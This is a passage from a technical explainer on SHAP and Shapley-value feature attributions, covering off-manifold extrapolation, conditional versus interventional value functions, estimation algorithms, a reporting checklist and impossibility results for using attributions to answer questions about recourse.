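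Training penalises errors only on the rows in the training data, so it does not distinguish between models that differ only on other inputs. A trained model's predictions on those other inputs depend on the learning algorithm. Someone who controls a model can change these predictions to produce explanations that misrepresent how the model uses a protected feature, such as race.

### Shuffled features and extrapolation

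Ordinary correlation between features causes a milder form of the same problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied it with permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's errors grow. Shuffling breaks the link between that feature and the other features, as the interventional value function does for a coalition that lacks only that feature.

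Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the weights gave the correct ranking of the features. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When all ten were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all produced the correct ranking. Hooker and Mentch then gave two of the features with weight 1 a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked everything correctly.

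A smaller simulation shows what went wrong. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$. The data therefore lay along a diagonal, and shuffling $x_2$ moved points into the empty corners. A decision tree divides the space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. A box that covers an empty corner gets its training points from one end of the diagonal or the other, so in many trees the prediction there depends on $x_2$. A hundred networks trained on the same kind of data failed differently, with predictions that agreed near the diagonal but diverged in the corners.

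Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Correlation again inflated the two features' importance in the forests, but not in the neural networks, which were very accurate. The size of the problem thus depends on the model and how it was trained, which makes it hard to predict.

Linear regression is safe from this problem only if it is a plain weighted sum of the features. Borgonovo and colleagues also predicted Boston house values with a regression that included products of pairs of features. It did better on test data than their neural network and random forest. Yet for one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448, and one of the predictions used to compute it was −1000. By efficiency, the SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.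 This house's prediction was below average, so the other features' SHAP values must have summed to less than −448. Extrapolation had little effect on the explanations of the other two models. A model can therefore have good test accuracy and still have this problem, because test accuracy is measured only on realistic inputs.

Frye and colleagues tested whether off-manifold inputs can make an explanation wrong. They generated data with 20 features. In 99% of rows, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy, so the five largest Shapley values for an outlier should belong to those five features. With interventional values, the top five included at least one other feature for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost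 no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. This happened far less often with conditional values.

This happens because mixing two normal rows can produce a row whose features are inconsistent with each other, which the model correctly flags as an outlier. The explanation then compares a real outlier with artificial ones. This evidence is more convincing than the tests in the previous section that used one side's formula to define the correct answer. But a model built to react to strange combinations of features is an unusually hard case for interventional values.

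### Changing the players

If we know exactly how the features are linked, the simplest fix is to choose different players. In the rent example, we can make width and length the only players and compute the area from them. Every coalition then describes a possible room, and the Shapley values are 105 for width and 35 for length in all three models.

Chen and colleagues, who argued that the choice of value function depends on the question, hope for a general way to rewrite models in terms of independent underlying factors. One could then change any factor without creating an unrealistic input. For most data nobody knows what those factors are, so other methods for avoiding unrealistic inputs have to learn from the data which combinations of feature values are realistic.

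### Learning what the absent features could be

Frye and colleagues estimate the conditional value function, which uses only realistic rows. They call the results on-manifold Shapley values and offer two ways to compute them.

One remedy is to learn a model of the data that can fill in absent features. An encoder network compresses a complete row into a few numbers, and a decoder network turns those numbers back into a row. A third network learns to produce the same numbers as the encoder from only the present features. To evaluate a coalition, one samples sets of numbers from the third network, decodes them into complete rows, runs the model being explained on those rows and averages its outputs. The same networks can be used to explain any predictive model of the same data. However, the decoder may produce unrealistic rows if it has learned the data badly.

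The second way avoids generating rows. A new network $g$ receives real rows with random features hidden and learns to predict the original model's output on the complete row. Training minimises the squared error

$$E\left[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\right].$$

For any set of known values, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average output given those values, which is the conditional value function. This approach runs $f$ only on real rows. It needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the first approach, but it requires training a new $g$ for each model being explained.

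The second method was also more accurate. Frye and colleagues measured the squared difference between each coalition's estimated value and the model's output. On survey data about drug use, which were simple enough for them to calculate the exact conditional values, the lowest achievable error was 0.0436. The second method had an error of 0.0441, the first 0.0536, and interventional sampling 0.0634. The order was the same on three other datasets. These results show that the methods estimate conditional values well, but not that conditional values make better explanations, because conditional values minimize this error by definition.

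Newer models reduce the work. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) use TabPFN, a network trained on over 100 million artificial tables that can make predictions from a new table without further training. For each coalition, they give TabPFN the columns in that coalition and the outputs of the model being explained. On seven closely correlated measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, the error was 1.1, against 8.7 for interventional sampling. The improvement was smaller on diabetes data with weaker correlations, where the error was 0.13, against 0.20 for interventional sampling.

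The method still has to handle every coalition. With 14 features from census data, there are 16,384 coalitions, and the calculation took about three days. A slightly more accurate method based on decision trees took 35 days, though on different hardware.

All of these methods can still credit a feature that the model ignores, and their explanations depend on a second model that may be wrong. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) argue in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that training $g$ is harder than training the model being explained.

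### Discarding unrealistic rows

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It intervenes on the present features but averages only over rows in a region $Z$ that counts as realistic:

$$v(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\right].$$

In the simplest case, one draws the absent features as in the interventional function, uses a classifier to discard the mixed rows that fall outside $Z$, and averages the model's outputs on the rest. $Z$ might be the smallest region that contains 99.9% of the data.

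This gives a guarantee that interventional and conditional values lack. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, the value of each coalition also differs by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ elsewhere. Each marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so each Shapley value differs by at most $2\delta$ between the models.

Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on a model that used only $x_1$, which had a correlation of 0.85 with an unused feature, $x_2$. They then changed the model outside the region that held 99.9% of the data, so that $x_2$ affected its output there. The change did not affect the model's test error. The table shows how often each method wrongly ranked $x_2$ first, among 500 inputs:

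| Method | Original model | Model changed outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

For the original model, conditional values ranked $x_2$ first in over 30% of cases. ManifoldShap therefore removed most of the effect of the change, but it produced a few errors where interventional values had none.

This problem gets worse as the features become more tightly linked. Suppose the model is again $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). To find the value of $x_2$ alone for the input (1, 1), ManifoldShap sets $x_2=1$, draws $x_1$ at random, and discards the row (0, 1). Only (1, 1) remains, so $x_2$ alone is worth 1 and each feature gets 1/4. Conditional Shapley values give the same result, which credits $x_2$ even though the model doesn't use it. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well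 when realistic rows fill only a small part of the space. Computing interventional values also generates impossible inputs most often in that case.

The analyst must also decide how large to make the region $Z$. A larger $Z$ brings the results closer to interventional values but includes more rows unlike the training data. The guarantee depends on how well the region is chosen, and it does not cover changes to the model inside that region.

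### Retraining without the absent features

The oldest fix is to retrain the model on every subset of the features, as the first work on explaining single predictions did. Absent features then don't need values, but the results describe a set of models, one for each subset, instead of the model in use.

Frye and colleagues did this for the drug survey, which has ten yes-or-no features, by training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the features, to predict whether a person had used LSD. Each feature's share of the forests' accuracy closely matched its on-manifold value for a single forest trained on all ten. A good model's average output, given some of the features, should be close to the prediction of a good model trained on only those features. When that holds, on-manifold values give much the same answer as retraining, with less computation. But the agreement also confirms that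 these values describe how the features relate to the outcome in the data more than how one particular model works.

Hooker and Mentch recommend versions that need less computation because they retrain only once per feature, after either removing the feature or shuffling it. In their ten-feature test, these methods ranked the two correlated features below the other three with the same weight, because each could partly replace the other, as in the leave-one-out problem from the glove game. On data about hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but quite low after retraining. This is probably because the data also include a "feels like" temperature, not because temperature is irrelevant to cyclists.

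Retraining some models takes little computation. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that TabPFN learns from whatever table it receives, so one can estimate its Shapley values by giving it tables with fewer columns.

### Behaviour on odd inputs is still behaviour

Defenders of interventional values can reply that a model's output on a strange input is a fact about the model. *Rational Shapley Values* argues that a deployed model's performance on hypothetical cases may interest users and regulators, even if those cases lie off the data manifold. Real inputs can also be stranger than the training data, because people make typing errors and populations change. A developer would want to know that the Boston model can predict a house price of −1000, and a method that evaluates only realistic rows would not reveal this.

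This is a good reason to test a model on odd inputs, but a weaker reason to average the results into an explanation of an ordinary prediction. The SHAP value of 448 does not show which inputs caused the problem, or whether any of them could occur. Borgonovo and colleagues found the prediction of −1000 by plotting all the predictions used to compute the SHAP value, which is a more useful check for debugging a model.

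Readers are unlikely to notice the problem from the explanation alone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts compared several kinds of Shapley explanation. The version they rated clearest draws each absent feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the absent features and so makes off-manifold inputs more common.

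## Computing and reporting SHAP values

The choice of players, reference input and value function determines the Shapley values. Calculating them from the formula requires the value of every coalition, and $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 coalitions. If each coalition's value is an average over 100 reference inputs, explaining one prediction takes over 100 million runs of the model. Practical methods therefore either exploit the structure of one kind of model or estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

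### Which models allow exact calculation

No known fast method works for every model. For neural networks with the interventional value function, computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard (*Verified SHAP*, 2026), which means it is at least as hard as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. *Verified SHAP* instead computes provable bounds on the exact values.

SHAP values can be hard to compute even for some models designed to be easy to interpret. An additive model sums one function per feature, so if the features are independent, each feature's Shapley value is its function's output minus that function's average output. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) still proves that SHAP is #P-complete for two popular kinds of additive model. The proof encodes a counting problem in a single feature's function, which makes the average hard to compute. In practice, people avoid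 this difficulty by averaging over a finite list of reference inputs.

Other models are tractable even without such a list. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that interventional values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. The result holds when the features depend on each other through a hidden Markov model, where each feature reflects an unobserved state that depends on the previous state.

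### Sampling orders

For any other model, one can estimate a feature's SHAP value by drawing random orders of the features and averaging the feature's marginal contributions. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders.

This error shrinks slowly, as a glove market with one left glove and three right gloves shows. The left glove's owner, A, adds 1 unless A arrives first, so A's Shapley value is 3/4 and each right glove's owner gets 1/12. With 100 random orders, the typical error is 0.043 for A and 0.028 for each of the others. The others' error is smaller, but it is about a third of their Shapley value. Reducing both errors tenfold takes 10,000 orders.

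Going through one order gives a marginal contribution for every feature, and these add up to the right total. Sampling separately for each feature takes about twice as many model runs per contribution, and the estimates may not add up to that total, but it allows more sampling for features whose contributions vary most. The survey by Chen and colleagues found that separate sampling did best on a model with 280 features, probably because many of them hardly mattered and needed few samples.

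A simple improvement is to use each order together with its reverse. In the glove market, 50 such pairs reduce A's error from 0.043 to 0.035 for the same number of orders. The equivalent for coalitions is paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition along with its complement, the set of all other players.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign:

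$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2}.$$

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. If player $i$ changes the even part by some amount when joining $S$, then $i$ changes it by the opposite amount when joining the players outside $S\cup\{i\}$. The two contributions have equal weight, so they cancel. The even part also cancels in a regression on paired samples, so it no longer adds noise to the estimate.

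### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the calculation into a regression. It looks for the sum $g(S)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$ that best matches $v(S)$ across coalitions. Each squared error gets the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the explanation to match their values exactly. For four features, the weight is $3/(4\cdot1\cdot3)=1/4$ for a coalition of one, $3/(6\cdot2\cdot2)=1/8$ for a coalition of two and $3/(4\cdot3\cdot1)=1/4$ for a coalition of three.

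The four-player glove market shows that these weights recover the Shapley values. The three right gloves are interchangeable, so each gets the same share, $b$. The shares must add up to 1, which leaves $1-3b$ for A.

| Coalition | How many | Weight of each | $v(S)$ | $g(S)$ | Total weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | $1-3b$ | $(1-3b)^2/4$ |
| one right glove | 3 | 1/4 | 0 | $b$ | $3b^2/4$ |
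| A and one right glove | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | $1-2b$ | $6b^2/4$ |
| two right gloves | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | $2b$ | $6b^2/4$ |
| A and two right gloves | 3 | 1/4 | 1 | $1-b$ | $3b^2/4$ |
| three right gloves | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | $3b$ | $9b^2/4$ |

The errors add up to $\left[(1-3b)^2+27b^2\right]/4$, which is smallest at $b=1/12$. That gives A 3/4, as before. If all 14 coalitions had the same weight, the regression would instead give A 13/16 and the others 1/16 each. LIME's rule-of-thumb weights generally don't produce the Shapley values either.

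Running the regression on every coalition saves no work, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that if the features do not interact, the answer is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine every coefficient. Fumagalli and colleagues credit Mayer and Wüthrich with the stronger result that paired samples give exact answers even when features interact in pairs. Interactions among three or more features still cause error.

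Kernel SHAP uses Lundberg and Lee's simplifying assumption that absent features are independent of the present ones. It therefore estimates interventional values rather than the conditional values in their definition of SHAP, and taking more samples will not remove this difference. The regression works with any value function, so Aas and colleagues could adapt it to conditional values.

### Tree SHAP

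A decision tree sends an input left or right at each split until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) use this structure to compute SHAP values faster. For $T$ trees, each with at most $L$ leaves and depth at most $D$, the time to explain a prediction from $M$ features grows as $TLD^2$ instead of $TL2^M$. Explaining a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

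There are two variants of Tree SHAP. The interventional one is easier to follow. It takes one reference input at a time and looks at each leaf separately. Suppose that a mixed input reaches a leaf only if $a$ particular features come from the input being explained and $b$ others come from the reference. The leaf then adds its prediction $p$ to $v(S)$ if $S$ contains all of the $a$ features and none of the $b$ features. In a random order, one of the $a$ features completes this condition if the other $a-1$ come before it and all $b$ come after it, so its share is

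$$p\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}.$$

Each of the $b$ features breaks the condition when it arrives right after the $a$ features are complete, so it gets $-p\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. Because Shapley values are additive, the method can sum these shares over all leaves and trees and then average over the reference inputs. Chen and colleagues single this variant out because it gives exact interventional values for a nonlinear model.

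The path-dependent variant needs no reference inputs. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, made this variant the default and described its results as conditional expectations. Chen and colleagues classify the results as biased estimates of those expectations.

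A small example shows the bias. Two features are each 0 or 1. In the data, 40% of rows are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), and the two mixed rows make up 10% each. A tree predicts 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and it splits on $x_1$ first. For the input (1, 1), the methods give:

| Features present | Conditional | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
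| $x_1$ only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **0.3, 0.3** | **0.3, 0.3** | **0.45, 0.15** |

When only $x_1$ is present, the path-dependent method takes the distribution of $x_2$ from the rows where $x_1=1$, which gives the conditional value. When only $x_2$ is present, it weights the branches of the first split without using the value of $x_2$, which gives the interventional value. A tree that split on $x_2$ first would compute the same function, but the two features' shares would swap.

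In this example, a feature's depth in the tree affects its Tree SHAP attribution. Lundberg and colleagues describe the method as impartial about depth, which is true of their test case, where the features are independent. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the method assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Here, that distribution depends on which feature the tree happens to split on first.

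The path-dependent method also assigns zero to a feature that no tree uses, whereas true conditional values can give it credit. The method is therefore not a reliable way to detect a proxy for ethnicity.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP handles a neural network one component at a time. It calculates Shapley values for each component's inputs and divides each Shapley value by the difference between that input and its reference value. The result is a multiplier, the credit per unit of change. The method then works backwards through the network and multiplies the multipliers along each path, as the chain rule in calculus does with derivatives.

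This is why the shares for the earlier model $x_1x_2x_3$ depended on how the network bracketed the product. Suppose it computes $h=x_1x_2$ and then $hx_3$. With all features at 1 and reference values of 0, the last step credits $h$ and $x_3$ with 1/2 each. Within $h$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a multiplier of 1/2, so they get $1/2\cdot1/2=1/4$ each, instead of the 1/3 that the direct calculation gives every feature.

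Here, Deep SHAP gives the same answer as averaging over only the orders where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are adjacent. It leaves out the two orders that put $x_3$ between them, and $x_3$ contributes nothing in either. The shares still add up to 1, but the method no longer satisfies symmetry.

Deep SHAP remains attractive because the computation it needs grows only with the size of the network and the number of reference inputs. Chen and colleagues describe several alternatives. DASP is less biased but slower, since it needs up to about $d^2$ model runs. Another method restricts each unit in the network to two to four inputs, which makes each unit easy to explain but can make the model less accurate. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. Each explanation is almost instant, but its accuracy depends on how well the second network has learned.

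### Newer estimators

Leverage SHAP is a recent, more efficient variant of Kernel SHAP that uses the same regression but samples every coalition size equally often. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for bounded value functions with $n$ players, a number of evaluations of order $n\log^2n$ is enough for Leverage SHAP, compared with $n\log^4n$ for Kernel SHAP. These growth rates do not determine how many evaluations a particular model needs.

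Other estimators replace the linear explanation with a richer one. Regression MSR fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions, calculates the trees' Shapley values and corrects for the mismatch with the real game. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced, fits a polynomial that contains only odd terms, since even terms cannot affect the answer. Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods using roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows the mean squared error for four of their eight games:

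| Game (number of features) | Sampling orders | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer (30) | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey (79) | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime (101) | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight games. But a method that assumes no interactions among five or more features did better on several tree models, including the cancer model, where its error was 0.00000064. It did badly on the two neural networks, where such interactions matter. The best estimator therefore depends partly on the model, even though all these methods treat the model as a black box.

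All of them also fix how they sample before evaluating any coalitions. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each coalition based on the results so far. It fits a statistical model that predicts the value of each untried coalition and how uncertain that prediction is, then evaluates the coalition and its complement that should reveal most about the Shapley values.

Across 14 games with 14 to 111 players, ShapleyOG had the best average rank at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy. It did less well on a few small games, for reasons that Rundel and colleagues could not identify.

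ShapleyOG also takes time to choose which coalitions to evaluate. This took under a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations of the larger games. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time when each takes 0.1 seconds or more. Excluding evaluation time, an earlier adaptive method needed 18 hours for a task that ShapleyOG completed in less than a minute.

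Sampling still produces large errors when there are thousands of features. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tested Kernel SHAP and an order-sampling method on text classifiers with 5,000 features. For each text, it divided the largest error on any feature by the largest attribution. Depending on the dataset, this ratio was typically 10% to 43% for Kernel SHAP and 16% to 84% for the order-sampling method. Errors that large could easily put a list of the most influential words in the wrong order.

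*QuadraSHAP* avoids sampling for these classifiers because their predictions are sums of product games. In a product game, each player $j$ multiplies the payoff by a factor $u_j$ when present, and the empty coalition is worth 1. The Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\left(1-\tau+\tau u_j\right)d\tau,$$

where $\tau$ acts as the probability that each other player is already there. For two players with factors 2 and 3, this gives 2 and 3, which add up to the rise from 1 to 6. The product inside the integral is a polynomial in $\tau$, so evaluating it at about $d/2$ well-chosen points gives the exact answer.

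### What a report should state

A SHAP value is hard to interpret unless its source says how someone computed it. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items and illustrate it with a credit-risk model:

| | What to state | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the exact output being explained | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns of a table |
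| 3 | The reference input or distribution | 1,000 rows of training data |
| 4 | The value function | Interventional |
| 5 | How the method chooses coalitions, or the path it follows | Tree SHAP's exact calculation |
| 6 | Which axioms hold and which do not | All of Shapley's, plus missingness and consistency |
| 7 | Number of samples, random seeds and estimated error | Exact, so no sampling error |
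| 8 | Whether attributions change when the model or data are randomised | Similarity below 0.1 with a randomised model |
| 9 | Measures of faithfulness to the model and of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems likely to apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Items 1 to 5 determine which quantity the numbers represent, and item 7 shows how precisely the method estimated it. The other items help a reader judge whether that quantity is useful. Item 6 needs care because "symmetry holds" is true of every exact Shapley value, but the symmetry may apply only to $v$ and not to the model.

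The example reports a measure of faithfulness but omits the measure of stability that is also listed in item 9. It also describes the calculation as exact, which is true only for the 1,000 reference rows used. A different 1,000 would give somewhat different values.

Whether SHAP values are exact can also depend on which model output they explain. Boosted trees usually add up to a score, which a nonlinear function then converts into a probability. Lundberg and colleagues point out that exact Shapley values can't be carried through this conversion in any simple way, so their software uses an approximation like Deep SHAP's. An explanation of a predicted default risk that is described as exact may therefore be exact only for the underlying score.

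When SHAP values are estimated by sampling, Chen and colleagues ask users to discuss whether the estimates have converged. Some software stops sampling once the largest standard deviation falls below a threshold, but the ranking of the features may still be uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest stopping only when further samples are very unlikely to change the ranking.

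## What a SHAP value tells you about a model's behaviour

Even an exact, fully documented SHAP value can mislead someone who wants to know how the model would respond to a change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature that outputs $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$. The feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the average output 0. A person with $x=1$ gets the maximum output, 2, so the feature's SHAP value is +2. Any change to $x$ would lower the output, but the positive value may suggest to someone who wants a higher output that they should raise $x$.

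People with $x=0$ and $x=2$ both get an output of 1 and a SHAP value of +1, but to improve their scores, the first should raise $x$ and the second should lower it. With only one feature, efficiency fixes the SHAP value at $f(x)-E[f(X)]$, so a better estimator would not help. This value compares a person's output with the population average, but the person wants to know how the output changes near their own $x$.

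Many practical questions are about how a model's output would change if its input changed. A rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the score (a question of recourse). A hospital may ask whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark (a spurious feature). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that, for flexible models, SHAP values alone cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

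### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, such as "near this input, the output rises with income" and "near this input, the output falls with income". The user then applies a rule to the input's attributions to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. The rule can be anything, including one that involves chance.

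Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. The two numbers add up to 100% for any rule that ignores the attributions. For example, a coin flip scores 50% on each, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. A useful rule must therefore have a sum above 100%.

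The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the interventional value function both qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional values but leave the proof to future work.

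There are two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that some reference inputs lie outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does inside the range, the class must include models that do the same there and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Neural networks built from ReLU units, a common type, can do this. Under these assumptions, every rule that uses only the attributions satisfies

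$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

In an invented example, two banks score applicants by income alone, and a higher score is better. Each bank explains the score of an applicant who earns \$40,000, using someone who earns \$80,000 as the reference input. Each bank's score changes linearly between the incomes listed.

| Income | Bank A's score | Bank B's score |
|---|---|---|
| \$35,000 | 45 | 55 |
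| \$40,000 | 50 | 50 |
| \$45,000 | 55 | 45 |
| \$80,000 | 70 | 70 |
| **SHAP value of income at \$40,000** | **−20** | **−20** |

A \$5,000 raise would help the applicant at bank A and hurt them at bank B, but the SHAP values are the same. Conversely, if bank A changed the score it gives an income of \$80,000 to 90, the SHAP value would become −40, even though its scores for incomes between \$35,000 and \$45,000 would stay the same.

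The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour inside the range and any target attribution, some slope outside the range produces that attribution. Linearity extends this to many features, because the model can be a sum of one function per feature, each adjusted separately. Two models that behave in opposite ways can therefore have the same attributions, so the user's rule rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both. Its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$, which gives the bound.

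Narrowing the range does not help, because the reference inputs still lie outside it. The gradient does give the answer if the range is small enough. An earlier theorem by Fokkema and colleagues showed that attributions can fail as a guide to recourse near a model's decision boundary. The new theorem applies at any input.

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study that used Shapley values to assess the eligibility rules of cancer trials. The study concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs features that take many values, and a trial either applies a rule or does not. The conclusion is still unreliable, because a rule's positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

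### Beyond the worst case

The theorem concerns the worst possible models, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues also offer two kinds of evidence about more typical models.

The first is a calculation for models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. In an example with $n=2$ and $a=1$, the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. At $x=1$ the output is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so the SHAP value is −0.75. But the slope there is $2-1=1$, so raising $x$ would raise the output. The proposition states that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of random draws of $a$. The signs always differ when $a$ is between 1/2 and 2, which has a probability of about 29%.

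This calculation requires the reference values to average zero, a condition missing from the printed proposition. Without it, the result can fail. For example, with $n=2$ and a single reference value of 0.9, the signs differ less than 1% of the time, because the reference is so close to the input that the attribution and the slope measure nearly the same thing.

The second kind of evidence is an experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three standard image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained each network's predictions for 20 test cases. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each case with one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range.

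The recourse task was to predict whether the output was higher on average after increases in the feature than after decreases. The spurious-feature task was to predict whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. Each prediction was based on whether the attribution, or its absolute value in the second task, exceeded a threshold, and 40 thresholds were tried.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The results are plotted as curves without summary scores, so it is hard to say exactly how close.

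The recourse task was also an unfair test of SHAP. In the earlier house-price model, each tree adds \$500, so a house with two fewer trees than average gets −\$1,000 for trees, even though planting one would raise its price. A careful reader would divide −\$1,000 by −2 trees to get the correct \$500 per tree. The experiment applied its thresholds to the attributions without this correction, so SHAP could have scored close to chance even on linear models.

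This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum instead of its mean, since no feature can be below its minimum. The theorem still holds because it covers every rule, including rules that make the correction.

The spurious-feature task avoids the problem with signs. But in a linear model, a feature at its average value still has a SHAP value of zero, so a small SHAP value does not show that the model ignores the feature.

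### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, one can rerun the model with a higher income and compare the two predictions.

For a spurious feature, one can try random values of the feature and see whether the output ever changes. Suppose that the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, and that somewhere in a range of length $\delta$ next to the input it differs from its original value by at least $\varepsilon$. The output must then differ over a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ long, so a random value detects the difference with probability at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. The chance that $n$ random values detect it is at least

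$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

(The published formula has $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which is right if the largest difference is not near the end of the range.) With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, each value has at least a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 values together have a 91% chance. If the model does not respond to the feature, its output never changes, so there are no false alarms.

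Testing combinations of features takes much longer, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for a detection rate above 90%. But their SHAP estimates for tabular data used 500 coalitions and 100 reference inputs, which could require 50,000 runs to explain one case.

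Direct queries also have limits, because they test only the changes someone thinks of trying and can create off-manifold inputs. SHAP values may still help in deciding what to try. Kumar and colleagues accept that the values might inform an investigation, but doubt that they can directly answer questions such as whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

### Rankings that reverse after retraining

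People also use SHAP values to rank features, often hoping to learn about the data as well as the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (very closely correlated).

Suppose two collinear features have equal effects on the outcome and play the same causal role. If training can produce a model that relies more on the first feature, then by symmetry it can also produce one that relies more on the second and predicts equally well. A ranking based on each model's attributions must therefore either tie the two features or reverse between the models. In simulations with equal effects, the order reversed close to half the time, regardless of how strongly the features were correlated. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, although they can rank the features consistently if the two effects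 differ.

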